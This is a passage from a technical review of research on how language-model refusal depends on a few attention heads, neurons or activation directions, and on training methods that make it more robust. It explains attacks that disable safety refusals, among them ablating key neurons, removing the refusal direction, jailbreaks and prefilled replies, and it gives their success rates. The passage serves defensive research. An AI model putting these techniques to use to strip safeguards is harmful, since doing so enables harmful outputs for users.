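Labunets tested the idea on a 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model. Across 60 harmful requests, the stable rank of the refusal activations was only about 1 to 3, close to that of the changes that training on refusals would produce. Labunets then trained versions of the model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, using refusals with 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different opening tokens. To make the comparison fair, Labunets tested each version at the first checkpoint where it refused at least 60 per cent of the questions. More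 varied openings led to a higher stable rank, and removing a single direction reduced refusal by less.

This is good evidence that repetitive openings can contribute to concentration, because the questions stayed the same while the openings changed. It is weaker evidence about large commercial models, because it comes from one small model and a few dozen harmless questions. Labunets left attacks on several directions at once for later work, and doubts that varied refusals would be a complete defence.

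Pretraining may also contribute to this concentration. Zhou and colleagues found that Llama-2's chat model and Vicuna, which different developers fine-tuned from the same base model, share many of the attention heads that matter most for safety. When they replaced the chat model's attention weights with those of the base model, it stayed almost as safe. Fine-tuning therefore seems to build on heads that already pick out relevant information, so there would be little pressure for other heads to become involved.

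### Backup that nobody planned

A trained network can also have some backup that its developers didn't intend. When a researcher silences one component, later layers can partly compensate, which is called self-repair. They can do this because they read from the residual stream, which all layers share, and may respond differently when something is missing from it. If an attention head normally contributes 10 units to a refusal signal and silencing it lowers the signal by only 4, other components have supplied the remaining 6.

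Srivastava and Panda silenced up to 20 of the top-ranked attention heads in each of three models and gave the models 50 harmful requests. The unmodified models had refused between 39 and 50 of these, and at most one refusal per model changed. Srivastava and Panda interpret this result as a sign that a part's influence can persist after ablation. Zhou and colleagues also suspect that this happens and that it leads researchers to dismiss some important heads.

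A simpler explanation for Srivastava and Panda's null result is that some of the heads they silenced may contribute little to refusal, since they chose heads for their attention to the system prompt. To demonstrate self-repair, they would need to measure each head's direct contribution and compare it with what the model loses when they silence that head.

*Perturbation Probing* partially tested for compensation and found little. Of its 50 neurons, 22 promote refusal and 28 suppress compliance. If each group could compensate for the loss of the other, removing both should do much more damage than the sum of the two separate removals. The combined effect was within 13 per cent of that sum. But these neurons are so close to the end of the network that few layers remain to compensate for their loss. Self-repair is more plausible for early heads, although it clearly has limits, since refusal in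 Huang and colleagues' models broke down after the loss of a few dozen heads.

### What ablation can establish

If switching off a part ends refusal, refusal depended on that part under the test conditions, but the part itself may not trigger refusal. Switching off an attention head that helps the model interpret the request could also end refusal. *Tripwire* makes a related criticism of earlier searches for safety neurons, which may have picked out neurons that matter for many tasks or that merely tend to be active when a request is harmful.

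A null result is also ambiguous, for the same reasons as with *E. coli* genes.

Targeted searches and random damage also test different kinds of robustness. Suppose refusal in a model with 1,000 heads fails only if ten particular heads are all lost. An attacker who knows which heads they are can disable refusal by removing just those ten, but if 50 heads fail at random, the chance that they include all ten is less than one in a trillion. Small critical sets are therefore evidence that refusal is fragile against someone who can find them, but much weaker evidence about how it would withstand hardware faults or other accidents.

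These limits matter more for explaining refusal than for judging how secure it is. If removing a few parts of a model stops it from refusing but leaves most of its other abilities intact, that is a weakness regardless of where in the model the decision to refuse takes place.

### Differences between models

Yu and colleagues also looked for the smallest fragment of a model that could refuse harmful requests with everything else switched off. This fragment contained 1.4 per cent of the neurons in Llama-3.1-8B and 9.1 per cent in Qwen3-8B. These figures need some caution, because a fragment that refused everything or wrote nonsense would also score well on harmful requests. Still, they suggest that how concentrated refusal is in one model is a poor guide to how concentrated it is in another.

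Srivastava and Panda found that the 20 top-ranked attention heads in Gemma-2-9B were spread over 14 layers, and that this model resisted an attack that worked on two other models, whose top heads were more concentrated in early layers. They treat this as an observation about three models, not a general law.

Other evidence suggests that the spread did not make Gemma-2-9B robust in general. When Coalson and Hong tested five models without extra safety training against six types of jailbreak, Gemma-2-9B had the highest average attack success rate, at 47.5 per cent. Llama-3-8B, one of the two models that Srivastava and Panda's attack had defeated, had the lowest, at 10.9 per cent. Gemma-2-9B was also one of the models whose safety refusals collapsed when Joad and colleagues removed a single direction, so its refusals still seem to depend on one direction even if its safety-related heads are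 widely spread.

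## Can training spread refusal over more heads and neurons?

If refusal depends on a few components because nothing in training pushed the model to use others, a developer can change that by switching off some components during refusal training. Several groups have tried this since 2025. Their models keep refusing after losing neurons that the original models needed in order to refuse, provided that training switched off the neurons on which refusal depended. The models also resist jailbreaks much better, but it is less clear that this is because refusal is more spread out, since ordinary refusal training can produce much of the same improvement.

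### Training with half the heads missing

Huang and colleagues switch off attention heads at random, a method they call attention-head dropout. It adapts ordinary dropout, a long-established technique that does the same to single units of a network. At each training step, the algorithm treats every layer as follows:

1. For each head, draw a 0 with probability *β* or a 1 otherwise.
2. Multiply the head's output by that number, which silences every head that drew a 0.
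3. Divide the outputs of the remaining heads by 1 − *β*.
4. Combine the outputs and add them to the residual stream as usual.

With *β* = 0.5, a layer of 32 heads keeps about 16 and doubles their outputs, so the layer's total output stays the same on average. The next training step randomly switches off a different set of heads. After training, all heads work normally.

The training data came from the models themselves. Huang and colleagues gave each model 256 harmful instructions and a set of harmless ones, recorded its answers, and then trained it to reproduce them. The loss is

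*L* = 0.2 × *L*(harmful, *β* = 0.5) + 0.8 × *L*(harmless, *β* = 0)

where each term on the right measures how improbable the model finds the recorded answers. The model therefore practises refusing with half its heads missing but answers ordinary requests with all of them. Lower dropout rates could cause overfitting and a notable loss of general ability. Huang and colleagues applied the method to every layer, including those that seemed less important for refusal, to avoid tailoring it to one model.

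Spreading refusal over more heads may protect against jailbreaks, even though a jailbreak doesn't remove any heads. Jailbreak versions of a request reduced the combined contribution of the eight highest-ranked heads along the refusal direction, and different attacks weakened different heads. If many more heads contributed to refusal, an attack would presumably have to weaken more of them.

After training, Huang and colleagues estimated a new refusal direction for each model, ranked its heads again and removed the highest-ranked ones. Harmful answers became more common much more gradually than in the original models. The retrained models also withstood four automated jailbreak attacks far better:

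| Model | Harmful answers under attack, before | After | Over-refusal, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 38–100% | 0–0.7% | 79.1% | 81.1% |
| Llama-3 | 74–100% | 0–1.3% | 62.6% | 60.2% |
| Qwen | 81–100% | 0–2% | 54.3% | 54.2% |
| Qwen-2 | 75–100% | 0–21%, mostly under 10% | 14.5% | 13.3% |

The over-refusal figures, which come from a deliberately hard test, barely changed, so the models didn't become safer by refusing more of everything. Scores on seven tests of general ability mostly changed by less than two points, and the largest fall was 2.5 points, for Llama-2 on science questions.

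### How much of the gain comes from dropout?

Huang and colleagues compared the retrained models only with the originals. Because the retrained models had also gone through ten passes of extra training on refusals, this comparison does not isolate the effect of dropout. The researchers report no third set of models trained on the same instructions and answers for the same number of passes but without dropout, which they would have needed to isolate its effect.

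It is hard to guess how those models would have performed. Training on the recorded answers without dropout might have changed little, because the answers were the models' own and the original models were already likely to produce them. But results from a related method suggest that extra refusal training can greatly reduce the success of jailbreaks. *NeuronGuard* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) trained one version of Llama-3.1-8B on refusals while silencing some of its neurons, and another on refusals alone. Across five kinds of prompt attack, the average success rate was 25 per cent without safety training, 9 per cent after refusal training alone and 1 per cent with the full method, so refusal training alone gave about two thirds of the improvement. The proportion may differ for head dropout, but Huang and colleagues' jailbreak results can't be attributed to spreading alone.

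The slower decay after head removal is better evidence of spreading because it concerns the damage that the training simulated, but stronger refusal could also produce it. Suppose a model refuses when ten heads together contribute more than 1 unit of refusal signal. If each contributes 0.15, the total is 1.5 and refusal fails once four heads are removed. If training doubles every contribution, the total is 3 and the model still refuses after six are removed, even though the signal comes from the same heads in the same proportions. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could compare the share of the signal that the top heads supply before and after training.

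Spreading a behaviour also doesn't make it redundant. A behaviour that depends on small contributions from a thousand neurons can still fail easily if their total is barely large enough to produce it. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) found that direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common form of preference training, reduced toxic language through small shifts across all of a model's neurons. The paper suggests, but doesn't test, that these shifts may only mask harmful abilities, so that a small disruption anywhere could bring them back. It also studied toxic language, which is not the same as refusal.

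### Silencing the neurons that carry the signal

Gao and colleagues' method, NeuronGuard, chooses which neurons to silence. A developer applies it while fine-tuning a model for some other task, such as judging whether a film review is positive. It first runs a set of harmful and harmless requests through the model and fits a linear classifier at each layer, which estimates the probability that a request is harmful:

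probability of harm = *σ*(*w* · *h* + *b*)

Here *h* lists the activations of the layer's neurons, *w* holds one weight per neuron, *b* is a constant and *σ* converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. High activation in a neuron with a large positive weight is a strong sign of a harmful request. NeuronGuard selects the 5 per cent of neurons with the largest weights in each layer.

A neuron that signals harm may not help cause refusal. But removing neurons found by a similar search made undefended models answer 81 to 89 per cent of harmful requests, so at least some of these neurons matter for refusal.

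Training then minimises a safety loss with three terms:

*L*(safety) = *L*(refuse) + *L*(refuse while silenced) + *L*(consistency)

The first term is small when the intact model gives a standard refusal to a harmful request. The second is the same term computed with the selected neurons set to zero, so only the other neurons can reduce it. The third is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's output probabilities with and without the selected neurons. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more.

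As other neurons take over the signal, the original selection goes out of date. NeuronGuard therefore repeats the search every 200 training steps and silences the neurons that now carry most of the signal. After this training, neuron removal succeeded on 4 per cent of harmful requests in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 26 per cent when the search ran only every 800 steps and 29 per cent when the researchers chose the neurons just once, using SafeNeuron's search.

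### Safety and the task pull against each other

The developer's own task has a separate loss, and the two objectives often conflict. In a large fraction of training steps, a change to the weights that improved safety would have made the task loss worse. Gao and colleagues detect this by comparing the two gradients, which give the direction of steepest increase in each loss. If their dot product is negative, the algorithm picks one gradient at random, *g*₁, and removes the part that opposes the other, *g*₂:

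*g*₁ (corrected) = *g*₁ − [(*g*₁ · *g*₂) / |*g*₂|²] *g*₂

For example, if *g*₁ = (3, 0) and *g*₂ = (−1, 2), the corrected gradient is (2.4, 1.2). It is at right angles to *g*₂, so a small step along it no longer works against the second objective.

Without this correction, accuracy on the film-review task fell from 92 to 59 per cent, and attacks that removed neurons succeeded on 80 per cent of harmful requests. The conflict is therefore serious, but it concerns individual training steps. The corrected version did well on both usefulness and safety, so the conflict doesn't prove that a finished model must give up one for the other. Gao and colleagues measured the conflict for the whole safety loss, which includes ordinary refusal training, so spreading refusal may not be the cause.

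The evidence of a trade-off is clearer for the number of neurons that training silences. Raising the share of neurons silenced from 5 to 25 per cent cut every attack's success rate to zero, but it also lowered task accuracy from 92 to 84 per cent.

### NeuronGuard under attack

The defence worked well at its default setting in all three models tested, which have 7 to 8 billion parameters. After fine-tuning on film reviews, neuron removal succeeded on 2 to 4 per cent of harmful requests, compared with 81 to 89 per cent without the defence. Prompt attacks succeeded on at most 1 per cent, compared with 15 to 41 per cent without it. Accuracy usually dropped by a few points across the four tasks, although one model lost seven points in mathematics.

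Gao and colleagues also tried two attackers who knew how the defence worked. One repeated the search and removal for several rounds to catch neurons that had taken over the signal. The other used a nonlinear classifier to find neurons that a linear one might miss. The first succeeded on 9 per cent of harmful requests and the second on 5 per cent, compared with 83 and 75 per cent against the undefended model. The tests are useful because the attackers searched the retrained model afresh, but they only cover attacks that remove neurons.

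Refusal training alone protected much less against neuron removal than against jailbreaks, reducing the attack's success rate only from 89 to 71 per cent. Most of NeuronGuard's protection against this attack must therefore come from its other components, though it is harder to say which. Silencing neurons during training without the consistency term left the success rate at 78 per cent, slightly worse than refusal training alone, so practising refusal without the key neurons was not enough by itself in this experiment.

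Gao and colleagues measured accuracy on the fine-tuning tasks but not over-refusal. NeuronGuard's safety loss uses only harmful requests, and a model that had started to refuse borderline questions could still classify film reviews correctly. Over-refusal occurred in tests of a similar method, *Mask2Shield* (Ying, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which silences a fixed set of neurons while the model learns to refuse. The method also trains the intact model to match its original answers to harmless requests. Without this second part, refusal phrases appeared in 27 to 73 of every 100 answers to school mathematics problems, depending on the model, compared with none when it was included.

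### What the theorem proves

Gao and colleagues support their experiments with a theorem about an upper limit on attack success. Suppose a layer has *s* safety neurons and an attacker can exploit each one with probability *α*. The probability of exploiting at least one is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *α*)^*s*

If NeuronGuard silences a share *ρ* of these neurons, fewer remain to attack:

*P*(defended) = 1 − (1 − *α*)^((1 − *ρ*)*s*)

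With 100 neurons, *α* = 0.05 and *ρ* = 0.9, the probability drops from 99 to 40 per cent. The theorem says that the defended model's limit is no higher than the undefended model's if

√(2*η*) ≤ *P* − *P*(defended)

where *η* is the largest average divergence between the outputs with and without the silenced neurons. In the example, *η* can be at most about 0.18.

The proof relies on five assumptions:

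- A linear classifier can separate harmful from harmless requests with few errors, and the search finds at least a fixed share of the true safety neurons.
- The attacker changes only safety neurons, and by a limited amount.
- Small changes to a layer's activations cause only proportionately small changes in the output.
- The average divergence stays below *η*.
- The attacker's chances of exploiting different neurons are independent.

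The last assumption excludes common-cause failure. The proof also assumes that the attacker cannot change silenced neurons, because their output is always zero. But NeuronGuard silences them only during training, so in the released model they are active again and the attacker can change them.

The formula also assumes that exploiting one safety neuron can be enough, which implies that spreading refusal over more neurons makes a model easier to attack. With *α* = 0.05, the attacker's chance is 40 per cent against ten neurons and 99 per cent against a hundred. If the neurons were truly redundant, like spare copies of a gene, the probability would be *α*^*s*, which shrinks as *s* grows. The theorem therefore describes the benefit of giving an attacker fewer targets, whereas the training is meant to make each target matter less. Lowering the upper limit on the attacker's success rate also doesn't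 guarantee a lower rate, so the experiments are the better evidence for NeuronGuard.

### Freezing neurons instead

SafeNeuron, which Wang, Liang and colleagues introduced in 2026, uses a milder intervention. It finds neurons that respond differently to harmful and harmless requests, then freezes their weights during preference training while the rest of the model changes. The aim is again to make other neurons learn to refuse. But frozen neurons still work, so if they already produce a refusal, the others have less to learn than they would if those neurons were silenced.

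Ying and colleagues compared SafeNeuron's published results with results for ordinary preference training, the control missing from Huang and colleagues' study. They used 313 harmful requests and searched each trained model afresh for neurons to remove. Averaged over nine models, the attack succeeded on 82 per cent of requests without extra training, 47 per cent after ordinary preference training and 29 per cent with SafeNeuron. Ordinary preference training, which doesn't treat safety neurons specially, again produced about two thirds of the improvement.

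The benefit of freezing varied widely between models. In Qwen2.5-14B, attack success was 81 per cent after ordinary preference training and 18 per cent when freezing was added, while in Gemma-7B it was 7 per cent with or without freezing. A tenth model, a small one trained for step-by-step reasoning, answered 257 of the 313 requests after SafeNeuron training, even with all its neurons intact.

Silencing worked better overall. Mask2Shield averaged 5 per cent over the same nine models, although in Gemma-7B it did slightly worse than SafeNeuron and lowered the mathematics score from 33 to 26 per cent. The comparison with SafeNeuron needs some caution, because Ying and colleagues measured their own models but copied SafeNeuron's figures from the original study. Gao and colleagues' results point the same way. In their tests, neuron removal succeeded on 21 to 28 per cent of requests against SafeNeuron,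 and the two informed attackers succeeded on 42 and 33 per cent.

Gao and colleagues attribute SafeNeuron's weakness partly to searching only once, since the signal can move during training. But Mask2Shield also searches only once. Whether spreading refusal requires repeated searches may therefore depend on the rest of the training method.

### Which damage to prepare for

Head dropout prepares a model to lose parts at random, while NeuronGuard and Mask2Shield prepare it to lose the parts that currently matter most. Two studies compared these choices directly, using neurons: Ying and colleagues' and *Addition by Subtraction* (Dashtbani and Dmitrienko, 2026). Dashtbani and Dmitrienko silence safety neurons in stages during preference training, starting with the most important, and switch them all back on at the end.

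Both studies included models with the same extra training but nothing silenced, and models in which training silenced an equal number of random neurons. They then searched each trained model for safety neurons and removed them:

| Model | No extra training | Nothing silenced | Random neurons silenced | Safety neurons silenced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 71 | 52 | 50 | 23 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 81 | 70 | 67 | 1 |
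| Qwen2.5-3B | 83 | 72 | 69 | 1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 75 | 38 | 33 | 2 |

The Gemma figures, from Dashtbani and Dmitrienko, are average harmfulness scores out of 100, based on the worst answer to each request over several rounds of removal. The other figures are the percentages of harmful requests that Ying and colleagues' models answered.

Silencing random neurons gave almost no protection beyond that of the extra training, while silencing the safety neurons gave much more protection in all four models. This is the strongest evidence that the choice of neurons matters, because the training was otherwise the same.

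Huang and colleagues' random dropout may still be useful. The neuron studies silenced at most about 5 per cent of each network. A random 5 per cent of neurons contains, on average, only 5 per cent of the important ones, so refusal is barely disturbed and the model has little to compensate for. Head dropout silences half the heads. If refusal depends on ten heads, about five of them are missing at a typical training step, which disrupts refusal severely. But all ten are missing at only one step in 1,024, so training rarely prepares the model for an attacker who removes the whole set. None of these studies compared random with targeted silencing of heads, or random silencing of half the neurons with silencing of a few.

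Dashtbani and Dmitrienko also silenced random samples of the safety neurons, changing the sample as training went on. The harmfulness score after neuron removal was 41 when they silenced a fifth of the safety neurons at a time and 31 when they silenced three fifths. Silencing all of them from the start gave 38, and silencing them in stages gave 23. So the schedule matters as well as the choice of neurons. Their explanation is that removing every safety neuron at once damages the model so badly that it struggles to relearn refusal from a small set of examples.

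When refusal depends on a small critical set of components, targeted damage may be a more urgent threat than random damage. Ying and colleagues removed 5 per cent of the neurons from a defended Llama-3.2-1B. The model answered 2 of 313 harmful requests when they chose the neurons at random and 18 when they chose those most strongly linked to safety. Some neurons still mattered more than others after training, but none of the sets they removed restored harmful answers on a large scale. When they removed the top-ranked 10 per cent, the model produced no valid answers. That makes the attack less useful, but without the same test on the original model, it is unclear whether training caused this failure.

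Targeted training may prepare a model only for the search used to choose the targets, but the evidence is mostly encouraging. Ying and colleagues trained their models using one search and attacked them using two others, and the models resisted both. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko found that removing three times as many neurons raised the harmfulness scores of their four trained models only to between 25 and 39, compared with 71 to 81 for the original models. Their training also helped against an attack on the refusal direction, which it had not simulated, and reduced the average success of ten kinds of prompt attack from 42–69 per cent to 13–33 per cent. Over-refusal stayed at 4 per cent or less, although the harmless test requests came from the same collection as some of the training examples.

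Protection was less consistent when the search changed. After neuron removal, the defended Qwen3-4B scored 13 with the search used in training and 44 with a different one. Gemma-2-2B scored 23 with the training search and 5 with the other, so changing the search doesn't consistently favour the attacker. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko say they did not directly measure how widely refusal had spread. They rely instead on evidence that refusal survives several kinds of removal, and they excluded attackers who retrain the model on harmful examples. Ying and colleagues also did not test retraining or unrestricted changes to the weights.

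## Can training build several independent refusal signals?

A model that spreads refusal over many heads or neurons may still depend on one refusal direction, because all those parts can write to it. Another group of methods therefore removes that direction during training. The first of these aimed to keep refusal working after one direction is removed. Fail-closed alignment, which Coalson and Hong introduced in 2026, tries to build several directions that can each sustain refusal.

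### Refusing without the direction

The approach goes back to ReFAT, a method from *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024). ReFAT is based on an experiment in three models, where four kinds of jailbreak all shifted a request's activations away from the refusal direction. When the researchers reset the component along that direction to its average value for undisguised harmful requests, the jailbreaks almost stopped working. Removing the direction during training might therefore prepare a model for many jailbreaks without having to generate any.

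ReFAT trains a model on 5,000 harmful requests paired with refusals and 5,000 harmless requests paired with helpful answers. For some of the harmful requests, it removes the refusal direction at every layer, so the model must learn to refuse without it. Because training keeps changing the model, ReFAT re-estimates the direction every four steps.

The researchers also trained models on the same data without removing anything. The table shows attack success rates in per cent, averaged over the four kinds of jailbreak.

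| Model | Attack | Original | Refusal training alone | ReFAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Jailbreaks | 17 | 17 | 8 |
| Llama-3-8B | Direction removal | 53 | 51 | 10 |
| Mistral-7B | Jailbreaks | 71 | 42 | 18 |
| Mistral-7B | Direction removal | 86 | 70 | 21 |
| Gemma-7B | Jailbreaks | 35 | 26 | 9 |
| Gemma-7B | Direction removal | 93 | 44 | 19 |

Refusal training alone gave about half of the improvement against jailbreaks in Mistral, a third in Gemma and none in Llama-3. It gave about two thirds in the neuron studies, so the results from these three models are better evidence that the simulated damage itself helps. Some jailbreaks still worked, often by getting the model to answer in another language or in slang. Yu and colleagues suggest estimating the direction from more varied instructions.

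Other groups have had less success with ReFAT. Coalson and Hong left it out of their comparison because it has no official implementation and they could not reliably reproduce its results. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, trained their own ReFAT versions of eight models. Removing the refusal direction from their version of Qwen2.5-7B gave an average harm score of 0.73 out of 1, compared with 0.80 for the original model. For an attack that starts the model's reply with an agreeable phrase, the score rose from 0.10 in the original to 0.53 in the ReFAT version. The benefit of ReFAT may depend heavily on the model or on how it is implemented.

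### Removing the direction at random

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, developed a variant called DeepRefusal. It estimates one direction before training and removes it at random layers and token positions. For each layer, the algorithm draws *Q* = 1 with probability *p* and *Q* = 0 otherwise. It draws *M* in the same way for each token position in the layer, and then changes the activation *h* to

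*h*′ = *h* − *QM*(*r* · *h*)*r*

where *r* is the refusal direction, scaled to length 1. With *p* = 0.5, both draws come up 1 a quarter of the time. DeepRefusal also trains the model to refuse after the opening of a harmful answer, since ordinary refusal training mostly affects the first few tokens of a reply.

The choice of *p* mattered a great deal in Llama-3-8B:

| *p* | Success of direction removal | Over-refusal |
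|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.7% | 20.0% |
| 0.1 | 79.7% | 22.0% |
| 0.3 | 73.5% | 23.5% |
| 0.5 | 3.3% | 28.5% |
| 0.7 | 0% | 40.5% |
| 1 | 0% | 49.5% |

Protection against direction removal appeared quite suddenly between *p* = 0.3 and *p* = 0.5. At *p* = 0.3, the algorithm removes the direction at only 9 per cent of layers and positions, so the model can perhaps still rely on it elsewhere. More frequent removal, above *p* = 0.5, added little protection but made the model refuse far more harmless requests. Results also varied between models. Direction removal still succeeded on 37 per cent of requests in Llama-2 after training, and an attack that disguises requests as programming tasks succeeded on 73.5 per cent in Mistral.

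Xie and colleagues also tried recomputing the direction during training, as ReFAT does. After this training, removing the direction still succeeded on 76 per cent of requests in Llama-3-8B. They found that the recomputed directions were unstable and often did not control refusal. This conflicts with ReFAT's published results, and neither paper resolves the difference.

### Why one replacement is not enough

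Training a model to refuse without one direction does not necessarily give it a backup. Suppose it refuses using direction A. If training always removes A, the model can learn to depend on direction B instead. If training then removes B but restores A, the model can go back to using A. It never has to refuse with both missing, so training doesn't force it to develop a third direction, C.

Xie and colleagues' tests suggest that DeepRefusal does more than move refusal to one new direction. They attacked the trained Llama-3-8B using directions estimated in five ways, including some chosen to be at right angles to one another, and no attack succeeded on more than 1.3 per cent of requests. But in Coalson and Hong's tests of DeepRefusal on the same model, removing a direction found by the usual subtraction succeeded on 16 per cent of requests, and removing one found by a gradient-based search succeeded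 on 37.5 per cent.

### Fail-closed alignment

Coalson and Hong's solution is to keep removing every direction that training has already found. Each round has four steps:

1. Search the current model for a direction that strongly controls refusal, both when added and when removed. The search starts from the usual subtraction and improves the result using gradients.
2. Add this direction to the list of those found so far, after checking that it is not simply a combination of them.
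3. Train the model to refuse harmful requests with every direction on the list removed, at all layers and token positions.
4. Train it to keep its original behaviour on harmless requests, with nothing removed.

The directions may overlap, so subtracting each one separately would remove the shared part more than once. The algorithm therefore constructs a matrix *Q* whose columns are unit vectors at right angles to one another and span all the directions found so far. It then computes

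*h*′ = *h* − *QQ*ᵀ*h*

For example, take an activation *h* = (3, 2, 5) and the directions (1, 0, 0) and (0.6, 0.8, 0). The directions span the first two coordinates, so removing their span leaves (0, 0, 5). Computing the component along each direction from the original *h* and subtracting both would instead give (−2.04, −0.72, 5), which still has a signal along both directions, now with the opposite sign. Removing ten directions takes away at most ten dimensions of a stream that typically has thousands.

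The training loss is

*L* = *L*(refuse, directions removed) + *λL*(stay close to the original)

The first term measures how improbable the correct refusal is under the model. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and trained models' predictions on harmless requests. Coalson and Hong set *λ* to 1. With *λ* = 0, one trained model answered only 41 per cent of harmless requests.

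The data consist of 5,000 harmful and 4,700 harmless requests, including 200 harmless ones that sound dangerous. Each model generated its own training answers, except that Llama-2 learned from Llama-3's answers to the 200 borderline requests because it already refused many harmless ones. In one experiment, using ready-made answers raised both attack success and over-refusal, possibly because the model also had to learn an unfamiliar style.

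Coalson and Hong ran training for ten rounds, then kept the version that best resisted attacks on 50 separate requests, so the final model could come from an earlier round. In Gemma-2-2B, the average success rate of four jailbreaks fell from 54.8 per cent before training to 1.2 per cent after seven rounds. Much of this improvement came in the first four or five rounds, and compliance with harmless requests stayed roughly constant.

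### Comparison with other defences

The main evaluation covered five models of 2 to 14 billion parameters and six kinds of jailbreak. Two were automated searches that used the target model's internal calculations, and a third used another language model to keep rewriting the request. These first three attacked each defended model directly, so they could adapt to it. The other three used human-written templates, persuasive rewording and scrambled word order.

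The table gives averages over the five models, except for direction removal, which Coalson and Hong tested on four. During training, two of the rival defences disturb either the input token vectors or the model's internal activations, using disturbances chosen to make the model fail.

| Defence | Jailbreak success | Success after removing one direction | Borderline harmless requests answered | Ordinary requests answered |
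|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.4% | 75.4% | 92.4% | 98.4% |
| Refusal training with harmful openings | 11.1% | 12.1% | 58.8% | 96.8% |
| Disturbed inputs | 4.5% | 5.5% | 46.4% | 94.7% |
| Disturbed activations | 2.1% | 22.4% | 61.2% | 94.0% |
| DeepRefusal | 3.3% | 11.8% | 59.6% | 94.2% |
| Fail-closed alignment | 1.6% | 2.5% | 79.6% | 97.5% |

Fail-closed alignment had the lowest attack success rates, but against jailbreaks it beat the best rival by less than half a percentage point, a difference that was not statistically significant. Its clearest advantage was that it refused fewer harmless requests. Coalson and Hong report 88.5 per cent compliance with these requests, compared with 70.5 to 77.8 per cent for the rivals. That figure is the average of the last two columns. Compliance with borderline requests alone fell by 13 points, and in Llama-2 it fell from 72 to 46 per cent. The borderline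 test had only 50 prompts per model, so small differences between defences mean little.

The average for refusal training is also misleading, because almost all of the successful attacks were on two models. Refusal training reduced jailbreak success to less than 3 per cent in Llama-2, Llama-3 and Gemma-2-2B, but these models then answered only 26 to 40 per cent of the borderline requests. Much of their resistance may have come from refusing anything that looked suspicious. Fail-closed alignment gave slightly better protection with much less over-refusal.

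Coalson and Hong also tested Granite-4.1-8B, a more recent model. DeepRefusal reduced jailbreak success from 46 to 0.7 per cent, and fail-closed alignment reduced it to 1.9 per cent. But DeepRefusal also greatly increased over-refusal. The model answered only 38 per cent of the borderline requests after DeepRefusal, compared with all of them after fail-closed alignment.

### How independent are the directions?

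Ten rounds of training do not produce ten equally powerful refusal signals. Coalson and Hong tested the ten directions from training in Llama-3-8B by adding each one to the model's activations on 200 harmless requests. Five of the ten reduced compliance to below 80 per cent, and three of these reduced it to below 10 per cent. In two Gemma models, only two directions reduced compliance to below 10 per cent.

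The researchers then removed the directions in the order in which training had found them. Even with all ten removed, the model answered only 1 per cent of harmful requests. In a comparison model, training had removed only the newest direction in each round. That model also had five directions that could induce refusal, but the share of harmful requests it answered rose steadily to 97 per cent as the researchers removed them.

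This comparison is strong evidence for removing the directions together during training. Without that step, training still produced several refusal directions, but the model had no backup once they were removed. The step matters less for resisting jailbreaks. When Gemma-2-2B was trained without it, jailbreaks succeeded about five times as often, but still far less often than in the original model.

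The experiment doesn't show that each of the ten directions can sustain refusal alone. Training had prepared the model to refuse with all ten missing, so when it did, it must have been using something else. To test each direction individually, the researchers would have to remove the other nine and prevent the model from using any other mechanism.

The later directions may also contribute little to ordinary refusals. Harmful requests clearly activated only the first five, and activations along the other five were close to zero. Coalson and Hong suspect that in later rounds the model learns to refuse through nonlinear mechanisms, which a search for directions would miss.

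Jailbreaks weakened all five active directions by 10 to 58 per cent. One automated search weakened each of them by 10 to 15 per cent. Two other attacks weakened the first two directions by more than half and the next three by 25 to 45 per cent. Coalson and Hong emphasise that no attack suppressed all five completely, which helps explain why the model kept refusing. But one prompt could weaken all five at once, so the signals did not fail independently. This is a mild form of common-cause failure, and an attack that weakened the signals further might defeat them together.

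Spreading refusal over several directions also seems to have made it harder to disable by removing neurons without damaging the rest of the model. In three of the four original models, removing safety neurons could raise the rate of harmful answers to at least 85 per cent while general accuracy fell by less than 8 per cent. After fail-closed training, reaching that rate reduced accuracy by about 19 per cent. Removing enough neurons could still make the model answer harmful requests.

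### Attacks that still worked

Fail-closed alignment gave uneven protection against attacks that supply the start of the model's reply. Across the five models, it reduced the attacks' average success rate from 49.6 to 21.7 per cent. The rate was at most 5.5 per cent against three models, but 83.5 to 87.5 per cent against Llama-3-8B. Yet Llama-3-8B resisted jailbreaks best, with a success rate of only 0.5 per cent. It could evidently refuse in several ways at the start of a reply but rarely recovered once a harmful reply was under way. Coalson and Hong accept that some models may also need training against this attack.

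Scrambled word order still succeeded on 21.5 per cent of requests to Gemma-2-9B, down from the original 82 per cent, whereas two rival defences reduced the rate to zero. Coalson and Hong suggest that the model may be good enough at unscrambling requests to follow them without recognising the harm. They note that the larger Qwen2.5-14B was much less vulnerable, so Gemma-2-9B may be an exception.

An attacker can also try thousands of random variations of a request until one works. This attack succeeded on 98 per cent of requests in the original Llama-2 and 14 per cent after fail-closed training. In Gemma-2-2B, fail-closed training reduced the rate from 82 to 12 per cent, while DeepRefusal reduced it to 8 per cent.

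Coalson and Hong did not test reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. They point out that such models are trained differently and may refuse through mechanisms that the search for directions cannot find, so the method might need changes to work on them.

### Changing the training data

Developers might also be able to make refusal less dependent on one direction without removing anything during training. In Labunets's chemistry experiment, making the openings of refusals more varied raised the refusals' stable rank and made removing one direction less effective. Labunets also compared groups of harmful requests in an unmodified model, and removing one direction increased harmful answers less in groups whose refusals had a higher stable rank. This second result is weaker evidence about varied openings because the groups also contained different requests.

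A higher stable rank does not guarantee the model a backup, because refusal could still need all of the directions. Labunets removed only one direction at a time, so the experiments can't show whether varied openings create a backup.

*An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (2025) also changes how models express refusals, by training them on extended refusals. According to Brugere and colleagues, this spreads refusal across token positions. This differs from the spreading in fail-closed alignment, because refusals at many positions could still depend on the same direction.

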